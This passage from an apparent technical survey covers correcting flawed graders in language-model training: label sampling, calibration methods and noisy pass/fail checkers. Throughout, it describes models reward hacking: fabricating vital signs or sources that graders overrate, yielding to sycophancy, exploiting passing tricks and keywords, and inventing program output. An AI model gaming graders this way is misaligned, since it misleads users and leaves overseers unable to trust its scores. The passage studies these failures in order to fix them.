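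The size of the effect is uncertain. In one of the three runs, after 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had at least three invented vital signs with base-policy labels, and none did with envelope labels. When Dandapanthula and colleagues reran the training twice with the same rubrics, the combined counts were 15 of 128 with base-policy labels and 10 of 128 with envelope labels. The gap was much larger in an earlier version of the experiment with older models, 17.4% against 0.2%, but that was a single run.

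A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the trusted labels and rated the final notes, with no physician involved. The experiment therefore shows that the corrected grader led to notes that this model preferred. The counts of invented readings are easier to trust than the model's quality ratings, because anyone can check the readings against the transcript. The training was a short DPO run on a fixed set of 256 notes written by the base policy, which differs from the tilt that the theory assumes.

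### The sycophancy experiment

The second experiment uses an artificial task, which removes most of these uncertainties. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. Dandapanthula and colleagues deliberately made the grader overrate the wrong answers by instructing it to reward agreement with the user. Because each question had only two possible outputs, they could compute the tilt and the envelope exactly. Each label replaced the grader's score for that answer with the true score.

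Without training, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it on the grader's scores at a pressure of 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base policy, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Labelling all 116 answers at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

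This strongly supports the mechanism but is only weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. There were only two possible answers, so the envelope landed on the wrong one half the time, which could not happen with free text. Labelling the judge-optimised model's answers again came close, with an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels.

The envelope did clearly better than sampling from the judge-optimised model only in a simulation where the grader overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. The judge-optimised model then produced mostly the worst of them, so labelling its outputs corrected the grader's score for that one but not the other three. A developer who suspects several unrelated weaknesses has some reason to prefer the envelope. Otherwise, sampling from the judge-optimised model is simpler and seems to give most of the benefit.

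### Fresh labels in every round

An established alternative is to label the latest model's outputs, retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. The first round labels outputs from the base policy, and each later round labels the kinds of outputs that the previous round of training made common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts. The labels came from a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for the true reward.

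Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, with most of the improvement in the first three, but some remained after the fourth in every design tested. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than keeping only the newest, which fits the coverage argument, since each round's labels cover only the outputs that were common at the time. Restarting every round from the same initial model was safest, because a model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The trained model had only 410 million parameters and the gold reward model 7 billion, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current systems.

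Each extra round requires another batch of labels and another training run. Envelope sampling also needs a preliminary training run, but it collects labels only once. It cannot detect weaknesses that appear only after the correction, though another round can.

### Labelling where the grader is uncertain

Research on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples, suggests collecting labels where a model is unsure. *CoAct* (2026) describes the standard rules: choose prompts on which the language model's outputs are most unpredictable, choose pairs whose predicted preference is closest to even, or apply both rules in that order. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for a method that favours near-ties, and reports more accurate reward models and better best-of-N results than existing selection methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback*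 (2026) also reports stronger reward models and fine-tuned models when an algorithm chooses which responses to compare.

The source of the pool can matter more than which of these rules is used to choose from it. In the running example, a pool of 200 base-policy answers has a 55% chance of containing no fabrication, in which case no rule can select one. Even if the pool contains an overrated output, that output may not look uncertain. The note with the invented blood pressure got full marks on every element of the rubric, so its score gave no reason to check it.

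A better measure of uncertainty can address the second problem. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty due to a near-tie between outputs, which more labels cannot remove, from uncertainty due to a lack of similar training data. Their reward model compares two outputs and estimates the second kind from how far the pair lies from its training examples, so it can flag an unfamiliar pair even when the predicted preference is strong. Pairs whose estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate judge, whose verdict replaces the reward model's.

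On RM-Bench, a test set designed to expose biases towards style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The gains after training were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with no routing, 29.8% when about 18% of pairs went to the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar share went at random. Smaller amounts of random routing gave 26.5% and 27.7%, worse than no routing, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The method also relies on the stronger judge being right, so it will not correct errors caused by a weakness the judge shares with the reward model.

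In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They applied DPO to the current model's own outputs and compared random pairs with pairs selected by a rule, which chose unpredictable prompts and then the responses with the widest gap in implied reward. Active selection made each cycle about 20 times slower without a meaningful gain in win rate. It did prevent some collapses in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In two settings, that model's average score on standard capability tests fell by 10 to 12 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The study tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used the labels to train the model directly instead of correcting a grader. The result is still consistent with the clinical experiment, where the largest difference came from which model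 had produced the outputs.

### Comparing the best available outputs

A developer can collect good outputs from stronger models instead of waiting for training to produce high-scoring ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify this in *Chasing the Tail* by calculating where a grader's errors matter. Suppose the true rewards of the base policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader's scores have the same spread but put some outputs in the wrong order. The tilt's KL divergence from the base policy then depends only on β. Its mean true reward is an average that weights each output in proportion to exp(u/β), where u is the output's score. At a pressure of 10 (β = 0.1), the top tenth of the scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A grader that ranks the top tenth correctly and gets the rest wrong therefore comes close to the best possible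 result at moderate divergence.

The base policy rarely produces good outputs, but a reward model trained on another model's outputs may learn that model's style. Zhang and colleagues use rubrics instead because they argue that explicit criteria are less sensitive to style. GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, compares the two highest-scoring candidate answers, and adds criteria that separate them. It then rescores the candidates and repeats the process. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring a statement that the patient needed urgent imaging.

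They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rubrics and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its health answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 22.4% after one comparison of good answers. One comparison of excellent answers raised it to 26.5%, and four comparisons of answers from a more varied set of strong models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was a deliberate choice to keep the labels and the evaluation consistent, but it leaves human preferences untested. Scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

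Over-optimisation still occurred with the refined rubrics, but later. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 only 40% of the time, counting ties as errors, and the refined ones agreed 48% to 49% of the time. Even the refined rubrics were therefore unreliable on strong answers, where Zhang and colleagues say accuracy is decisive.

In the calculation, an output's weight depends on the grader's score, so the outputs that matter are those that score highly, whether or not they are good. Comparing excellent answers helps a grader tell excellent from very good, but it may never expose a worthless answer that scores just as well, because strong models seldom write one. In the running example, a grader trained this way could get better at telling thorough answers from plain ones and still give the fabrication full marks.

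## Fitting a correction to the raw scores

Once experts have labelled some outputs, a developer can fit a *correction*, a rule that turns the grader's raw score into a better estimate of the true reward. The simplest corrections use only the score. For these, the tilt singles out an ideal. Suppose training uses f(score), where f is any function. The tilt multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so their average true reward stays what it was in the base policy:

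m(s) = mean( true reward, given score = s ), over outputs of the base policy

Whatever f is, responses with score s still have an average true reward of m(s) after training. So for every β, the f that maximises J, with the true reward in place of the score, is m. Replacing each score s with m(s) is what we earlier called rating calibration on the base policy.

The most direct way to estimate m is *histogram binning*, which divides the score range into bins and replaces each score with the average label in its bin. With ten equal bins and plenty of labels, the three answers in the running example would get 0.4, 0.8 and 0, and the fabrication would no longer be rewarded. But the top bin would contain only about three of every thousand labels on base-policy outputs, which is usually too few for a reliable average. Most other methods need fewer labels because they assume that a higher score never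 means a worse output on average, but reward hacking often violates this assumption.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

*Temperature scaling* adjusts a predicted probability with a single number, T:

corrected = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −z/T ) ), where z = log( p / (1 − p) ) and p is the original prediction

A T above 1 pulls every prediction towards 0.5. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, z is the gap between two scores. In the earlier reliability table, with 100 pairs of answers, the T that minimises the logarithmic score is about 1.84. It changes predictions of 60%, 80% and 95% to 56%, 68% and 83%, and the expected calibration error on those pairs falls from 0.07 to 0.03. The prediction for the closest pairs was exactly right and gets worse, because T divides every gap by the same number. Like any rescaling of the scores, temperature scaling amounts to a change of β, so it can fix optimisation pressure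 that is too strong or too weak, but it cannot fix a bad output scoring higher than a good one.

*Platt scaling* adds a second number, which shifts the level:

corrected = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(A × score + B) ) )

The developer rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then chooses A and B to minimise the logarithmic score on the labels. Estimating only two numbers takes few labels. But if A is positive, the corrected score always rises with the raw score, so the output with the highest raw score keeps the highest corrected score, however low its labels are.

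### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labels. It assumes no particular curve. The standard algorithm, *pooling adjacent violators*, works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled outputs by score and average the labels at each score.
2. Find two neighbouring groups where the higher-scoring group has the lower average.
3. Merge them and give both the average of all their labels.
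4. Repeat until no average is lower than the one before it.

Suppose experts label 1,000 base-policy answers from the running example, with the expected mix of 700 plain, 297 thorough and 3 fabricated. Their labels average 0.4 for the plain answers (raw score 0.4), 0.8 for the thorough ones (raw score 0.8) and 0 for the fabricated ones (raw score 1.0). The last average is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm merges the top two groups and gives both their combined average, (297 × 0.8 + 3 × 0)/300 = 0.792. That is above the plain answers' 0.4, so the algorithm stops.

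The table compares this result with other corrections fitted to the same labels. The last two columns describe the tilt at a pressure of 20.

| Correction | Plain | Thorough | Fabricated | Fabricated share | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 35.5% | 0.516 |
| Straight line | 0.402 | 0.785 | 0.977 | 31.8% | 0.546 |
| Platt scaling | 0.402 | 0.786 | 0.896 | 8.3% | 0.733 |
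| Isotonic regression | 0.400 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.0% | 0.792 |
| Histogram binning | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.800 |

The straight line barely helps because only three labels in a thousand show that the fabrication is worthless, too few to move the line much. Platt scaling does better because its curve flattens near the top, but fabrication still becomes common at higher pressure, and at a pressure of 40 the model would fabricate 45% of the time. Isotonic regression gives the fabrication and the thorough answer equal scores, so the model would fabricate at most 1% of the time at any pressure.

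Merged groups also provide no training signal for preferring one output in a group over another. When there are few labels, noise in them may have hidden real differences in quality within a group.

### The effect of where the labels came from

Isotonic regression is sensitive to the mix of labelled outputs. If the labels come from the judge-optimised model at a pressure of 20, where the fabrication is common, the top two groups merge at 0.516 instead of 0.792. A model trained on these scores would still give the plain answer 19% of the time, and its mean true reward would be only 0.72. The result is even worse if the labels come from the envelope, with a third on each answer. The top two groups then merge at 0.4, which is also the plain answer's score, so all three answers score the same and the scores provide no training signal.

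The sampling methods that find rare errors best therefore need an extra step before the developer fits a score-only correction. The developer can weight each label by the share of base-policy outputs that have the same score, divided by the share of labelled outputs that have it. Estimating these shares requires only the grader's scores, which are easy to collect. In the example, the weights restore the value of 0.792 for both sources of labels.

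In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured a similar effect with real scores. They used a correction fitted to labelled pairs to estimate how often one chatbot answer beats another. The true rate was about 51%. When they changed the labelled set so that its rate was 30%, the estimate was 14 percentage points too low, and at 70% it was 14 points too high.

A different problem arises when no label falls near the highest scores, as often happens with a few hundred labels on base-policy answers. In the running example, the labels then determine the correction only at 0.4 and 0.8, and the method has to extrapolate to 1.0. A straight line through the two points gives the fabrication a corrected score of 1.0, so nothing improves. Platt scaling gives it 0.91 and a share of 8%. Capping every higher score at the highest corrected value among the labelled outputs gives it 0.8,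 for a share of 1.0% and a mean true reward of 0.79, almost the same as if the missing labels had been available.

Capping is a sensible default when the labelled outputs are a random sample from the base policy. Outputs missing from such a sample are probably rare, and the cap stops them from getting more reward than the best labelled ones. The cap also removes any extra reward for answers better than those the experts saw. To reward those answers safely, the developer needs labels on high-scoring outputs.

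### Quantile matching

*Quantile matching* gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ratings. It replaces a score with the human rating at the same position in the ranking:

corrected(s) = F_human⁻¹( F_judge(s) )

Here F_judge(s) is the share of the judge's scores that are no higher than s, and F_human⁻¹ converts that share into a human rating. If 70% of the judge's scores are at or below 4, and 70% of human ratings are at or below 3, a 4 becomes a 3. Unlike isotonic regression, the formula doesn't depend on which rating belongs to which output. In the running example it produces 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. These scores are good only because no answer deserves more than 0.8. If experts had rated even a few other answers 1.0, the fabrication could have kept its top score.

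*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections on five datasets of human ratings from 1 to 5, using four judges and testing on a held-out 30% of the data. Quantile matching, updated one label at a time, ranked first overall. It reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and the Wasserstein distance between the judge's and humans' score distributions by 28%. In the results table, it ranked first on seven of the 15 combinations of dataset and metric, although the count in the paper's conclusion is eleven. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.57 points but increased the Wasserstein distance by 9%.

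That increase in distance may not be a defect for training. A judge's scores explain only part of the variation in human ratings, so the average human rating at each score varies less than the ratings themselves. The tilt needs those averages. Quantile matching restores the full spread of the ratings, which exaggerates the differences between outputs. If a judge gave scores at random, quantile matching would still match their distribution to that of human ratings, and training would reward noise. Isotonic regression with enough labels would give nearly every output the same score. Subasic and colleagues tested the corrections only for evaluation, so their ranking is weak evidence of which one to use for training.

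The results are more useful for deciding how many labels to collect. Stopping after 200 labels left the typical run 5% to 6% worse than its own best result, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% worse. For methods fitted in one go, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. These figures measure average error on ordinary outputs, not errors on rare, high-scoring ones. Correction also didn't improve the judges' ranking of outputs, as the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after.

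### Testing a correction on labels it has not seen

A developer needs to test a correction on labels that were not used to fit it. In isotonic regression, for example, each group's corrected score is the average of its labels, so a reliability diagram drawn from the fitting labels, with one point per group, always shows perfect calibration. A developer who must also choose between methods or settings needs two held-out sets, one for choosing and one for the final test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, split their data this way, using 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

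*Cross-fitting* makes better use of scarce labels. With 200 labels, a developer might form five groups of 40, fit the correction on four groups, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each group has been left out once. Every labelled output then has a corrected score from a fit that didn't use its label, and the final correction can be fitted on all 200. Answers to the same prompt should stay in one group, because otherwise the labels used for fitting can carry information about the held-out answers.

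The leftover errors from cross-fitting can also improve an estimate of a model's average quality. Landesberg and Narayan use

estimate = mean corrected score of all outputs + mean of ( label − cross-fitted score ) over labelled outputs

They combined this with repeatedly refitting the correction on random resamples of the prompts, to account for uncertainty in the correction. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the fitted correction as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time, and intervals from raw judge scores never contained it.

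Held-out labels for one model's outputs cannot show whether the correction will work on another model's outputs. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend auditing the correction on each model with 50 to 200 new labels, to check whether label minus corrected score averages zero. They fitted a correction to answers from Llama 3.3 70B and audited it on four other sets of answers to the same prompts. It passed for the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and a larger model. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

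A trained model needs the same audit. The audit can miss errors that cancel out, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately when the stakes are higher. The top tenth matters most for a model in training.

### Using more than the score

A correction that uses only the score can't separate a good output from a bad one with the same score. That takes other information about the output. This limitation does little harm when the bad output is rare, as in the running example. But if the fabrication and the thorough answer had the same score and were equally common in the base policy, the model could never give the thorough answer more than half the time.

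Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found this limit in *process reward models*, which score each step of an unfinished solution. They read each score as the probability that the solution would end correctly, and estimated the actual probability by having a language model continue each partial solution eight times. The reward models were overconfident, especially on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning often helped with weak language models, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated almost everywhere. These corrections typically failed on AIME, because the same score meant a much lower chance of success there than on the easier problems used for fitting.

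Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small part of the reward model on the measured success rates for 500 easier problems, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step. For one language model with 7 billion parameters, the expected calibration error on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Part of this drop may be easy to achieve, since predicting a low chance of success for every hard problem also gives a small error. When they weighted all bins equally, the error was still between 0.13 and 0.40 for the six language models they tested.

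Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample for a problem, up to 64. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the raw scores were so much too high that the rule stopped after about one sample, and the language model got 75.7% right. With corrected scores, the same model used 31% of the full budget and got 85.7% right, close to the 86.4% from always drawing 64. The level of the scores clearly mattered here, but Park and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores. Training would add a complication, because the chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on the model that continues it. As the model improved, the old correction would make the scores too low.

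*Two-stage isotonic regression*, from Landesberg and Narayan, is a cheaper way to use extra information. The first stage fits a smooth function that predicts the label from the score and another measurable property, such as the length of the answer. It then ranks the outputs by this prediction. The second stage applies isotonic regression to the ranks:

corrected = h( rank of g(score, length) ), where g is smooth and h never decreases

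Two answers with the same score but different lengths can now get different corrected scores. The second stage also makes the average corrected score match the average label on the data used for fitting.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, supplied the trusted labels. Across all settings, the raw scores put pairs of models in the right order 90.9% of the time, ordinary isotonic regression 91.8%, and the two-stage version with length 94.4%. Isotonic regression reduced the typical error in a model's average quality from 0.083 to 0.023, while the two-stage version reduced it to 0.026. Adding length therefore improved the ranking of models but not the estimates of their average quality. This test used no human labels and the study included no training, so the results show only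 that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's average scores.

Li and colleagues use many more properties, including readability, word counts and topic, to predict when each of ten judges will agree with human experts. For each output, they average the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. They report that this average correlates better with human ratings than the scores from any fixed panel they tested, again for evaluation only. A correction with dozens of inputs needs far more labels than one with a single curve, and it can fail in more ways on outputs unlike those used to fit it.

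### A separate correction for each category

A judge may be too harsh on one quality and too generous on another. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human and judge scores for customer service calls. In telecom calls, human scores were 3.1 to 5.6 times the judges' scores on one safety measure, but 0.12 to 0.27 times the judges' scores on reaching the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors. Raising all the judge's scores to fix the safety measure would make the other error worse. The ratios were much closer to one in retail calls, so even a correction for a single measure might not carry over between industries. Human annotators disagreed most about the goal measure, and fitting a correction to one annotator's scores would partly copy that person's habits.

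A *lookup table* can hold a separate correction for each category. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) built one in *SCRIBE* for a model that solves problems with software tools. They divided solutions into subgoals and sorted these into about 900 categories by the skill involved. A judge, GPT-5-mini, scored every subgoal from 0 to 3. For each category and score, they calculated how often the whole task succeeded. If subgoals with a 2 led to success about as often as those with a 3, the table raised the 2. It lowered scores when tasks succeeded less often than the scores suggested. It kept the order of the scores within each category.

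About 900 categories with four scores each make some 3,600 entries, so ten labels per entry would require 36,000 labels. Collecting that many is feasible when a program can check the final answer, but rarely when experts have to do the labeling. Whether the whole task succeeded is also an imperfect label for a single step, because a correct step can be part of a solution that fails later.

Unlike the other studies of corrections in this section, Jiang and Ferraro trained a language model on the corrected scores. They used GRPO with a reward that weighted the final answer 0.7 and the subgoal scores 0.3. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 43.3% to 63.3%. Training with the same judge's scores for individual steps, without the categories, raised accuracy to 51.7%. The 11.6-point advantage is large, but the method also gave the judge a detailed rubric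 for each category, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the rubrics and how much from the table. When the subgoal scores had a weight of 0.7 instead, accuracy fell to 33.4%, below the model's starting point.

The judge also rescored 20 fixed subgoals per type of task at five points during training, and only two scores changed. This shows that the judge was consistent. Because neither the judge nor the subgoals changed, the test can't show whether the scores stayed accurate on the new outputs that training produced.

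### Editing the judge's rubric

When the grader is a language model, a developer can also change its instructions. The grader then rescores each output under the new rule, so it can give different scores to outputs that had tied. In the clinical notes experiment, for instance, the rewritten rubrics penalised unsupported content. Jiang and Ferraro's rubrics list common mistakes and the score each deserves. For example, a solution that shows a whole number must be below 44.75 but never concludes that it is at most 44 should get 2 out of 3 for that step.

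A rule works only if the judge can apply it. In the running example, giving zero to any answer with nonexistent sources would remove the fabrications if the judge caught them all, but a judge without a search tool might miss some. Suppose it catches nine out of ten and the rest keep their score of 1.0. The model's fabrication rate then rises from 5% at a pressure of 20 to 75% at a pressure of 40, because training concentrates on the fabrications that the judge misses.

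A numerical correction can limit this damage, but the developer has to refit it after editing the rubric, because the old correction was fitted to scores the judge no longer gives. The expert's ratings of the same outputs remain valid, so only the judge has to score them again. Labels that guided the edit should stay out of the final test, since the new rubric will probably do unusually well on them. In the example, capping the new scores at 0.8 would keep the missed fabrications to about 0.1% of the model's answers, even at a pressure of 40.

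## Correcting for pass/fail graders that make mistakes

A pass/fail checker gives only two scores, so no correction based on the score can separate a right answer from a wrong one that passed. A developer can still measure how often the checker errs and work out how those errors will affect training. The effect depends mostly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

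### Measuring the two error rates

The *false-positive rate* (FP), or false-pass rate, is the share of wrong outputs that pass. The *false-negative rate* (FN) is the share of correct outputs that fail, which equals one minus the sensitivity.

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen outputs and find 160 wrong and 40 right. If the checker passed 16 of the wrong ones and failed 8 of the right ones, the estimates are 10% and 20%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion p estimated from n cases, is

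( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2% to 15.6% for the false positive rate and from 10.5% to 34.8% for the false negative rate. The second interval is wider because that estimate uses only 40 correct outputs. Finding no errors doesn't mean the rate is zero. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 100 decisions by a language-model judge, found no mistakes, and concluded with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 3%.

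*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example because "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". Language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Error rates also depend on the model being graded. One judge that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

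### Random errors shrink the signal

Errors are random if they depend only on whether the output is right, and the checker in effect draws them afresh each time. Writing truth as 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one,

mean verdict = FP × (1 − truth) + (1 − FN) × truth = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × truth

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the average score is 0.1 + 0.7 × truth, where truth is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Right outputs average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so right outputs still score higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The constant 0.1 doesn't affect the tilt, and the smaller gap has the same effect as dividing β by 0.7. If 20% of the base policy's outputs are right, then at β = 0.2 the tilted policy is right 97.4% of the time with a perfect checker and 89.2% with this checker. Lowering β to 0.14 brings this back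 to 97.4%.

The factor 1 − FP − FN is called Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed its role in GRPO without a KL penalty. Their model predicts that if the index is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If the index is zero, training doesn't improve accuracy, and if it is negative, training reduces accuracy.

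A developer who knows both rates can undo the shrinkage:

corrected verdict = (observed − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so right outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The same formula turns an observed pass rate of 24% into an estimated accuracy of 20%. That estimate is sensitive to the error rates, ranging from 13% to 24% across the interval for FP alone.

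The correction also multiplies the variance of the verdicts by 1/0.7², or about 2. A developer would need about twice as many rollouts to bring the variance of their average back to its original level, or 100 times as many if the two error rates added up to 90%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the *backward correction*. GRPO would cancel the correction when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, so they apply it later in the update. Their alternative, the *forward correction*, needs only FN. It weights each rollout's contribution to the update by FN if it passed and FN − 1 if it failed, which here means 0.2 and −0.8. Right outputs then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7. Training makes wrong outputs less likely, and right ones gain the probability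 that the wrong ones lose. The forward correction doesn't divide by a small number, so the variance doesn't become very large.

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, injecting errors into the verdicts at a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. With either correction, the models did nearly as well as with perfect verdicts. When the corrections were given inaccurate error rates, the backward correction did worse if the rates were overestimated, while the forward correction's results hardly changed.

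They also tested the forward correction on a real rule-based checker. They sent a random share of its rejections to a small language-model judge and used the share overturned to keep a running estimate of the checker's false negative rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 41.1% with the checker alone and 43.1% with the correction. The other three models gained 1.4 to 2.4 points. Letting the judge overturn individual rejections gave 39.3%, and replacing the checker with the judge gave 29.6%. The judge was more useful for estimating the error rate than for deciding individual cases, probably because its false positives didn't become rewards when it was used only for the estimate.

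### Errors that depend on the output

Now suppose that 20% of the base policy's outputs are right, 1% are wrong but use a trick that always passes, and the other 79% are wrong and fail. FP is only 1/80, or 1.25%, and Youden's index is almost 0.99, so random errors at these rates would hardly matter. Under the tilt, the share of outputs that use the trick is

0.01 · exp(1/β) / ( 0.21 · exp(1/β) + 0.79 )

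As β approaches zero, the trick's share approaches 1/21, or 4.8%. It can't go higher because the tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, which leaves one trick for every 20 right answers. The fabrication in the running example had no such limit because it scored higher than the good answer. But unlike with random errors, the trick's share doesn't fall to zero, and neither correction can remove it because both treat all passes alike.

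In actual training, the trick's share of outputs can go well past 4.8%. One reason is that the calculation assumes every prompt is alike. Suppose right answers make up 40% of the outputs on half of the prompts and never appear on the other half, while the trick has a 1% share everywhere. The averages are unchanged, but the trick's limit is now 1/41 on the easier prompts and 100% on the harder ones, or 51% overall.

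Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the ratio of tricks to right answers. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of GRPO, when several kinds of output earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. If the right answers were split among 40 approaches, each with a 0.5% share, the trick would be the most common kind of passing output, and their result implies that it would take over. Networks also generalise, so a stock phrase that earns a reward on one prompt becomes more likely on others. A model of limited capacity may also concentrate on a few passing outputs.

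Labelling outputs at random would find the trick once in every 100 outputs, while labelling only those that pass would find it once in every 21. To convert the share of passing outputs that are wrong into FP, a developer also has to label some rejected outputs and weight the two groups by the checker's overall pass and fail rates.

### Why experiments disagree about noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models can tolerate a lot of noise, while Zhu and Kang found it destructive. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers with different blind spots and found both outcomes. Sorting the errors by kind resolves most of the disagreement. The table's figures for Rad and colleagues and for Egashira and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi.

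| Study | Model and task | Errors | Random or systematic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | Flipped verdicts, Youden's index 0.3 | Random | 14.6% to 16.0% accuracy, against 20.8% with no errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, short Python programs | All verdicts inverted in 20% of groups | Random | Within 1 point of the error-free score of 0.890 |
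| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, short Python programs | 10% of single rollouts inverted | Random | Best score 0.864, against 0.900 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Wrong reference answers for 10% or 100% of problems | Systematic | 1.5 or 9.8 points lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, decimal sums | Right answers in a common format fail | Systematic | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
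| Egashira and colleagues | As above | Any output containing "Certainly" passes | Systematic | 64.3%, against 85.6% |
| Egashira and colleagues | As above | Any output containing "python" passes | Systematic | 0.6%, against 85.6% |

Plesner and colleagues' mildest result occurs because inverting every verdict in a group exactly reverses its advantages. With 20% of groups inverted, the average signal keeps the correct direction at 60% of its strength. Inverting verdicts on single rollouts also changes which outputs look best within a group. The evidence that training tolerates grader errors is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

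Random noise can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% in mathematics with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although that rate gives a Youden's index of 0.4, which should only slow learning. In another experiment, by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training in that experiment had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a permanent loss.

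Zhu and Kang tested a different kind of error by taking the wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes. On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker always rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one that the model already tends to give. When 50% of the references were wrong, the forward correction and several other modified algorithms did no better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below training on clean data. They also found that at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong in an earlier experiment, which had more optimistic results, were right. Correcting the references is a more dependable remedy. Zhu and Kang found and fixed errors in 62% of a sample of 600 database-query problems, and models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

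The effect of each of Egashira and colleagues' keywords depended on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. A model can open with "Certainly" and still work out the answer, but once every rollout passes, the model has nothing left to learn from. With "python", the model wrote code and then made up the number it would print.

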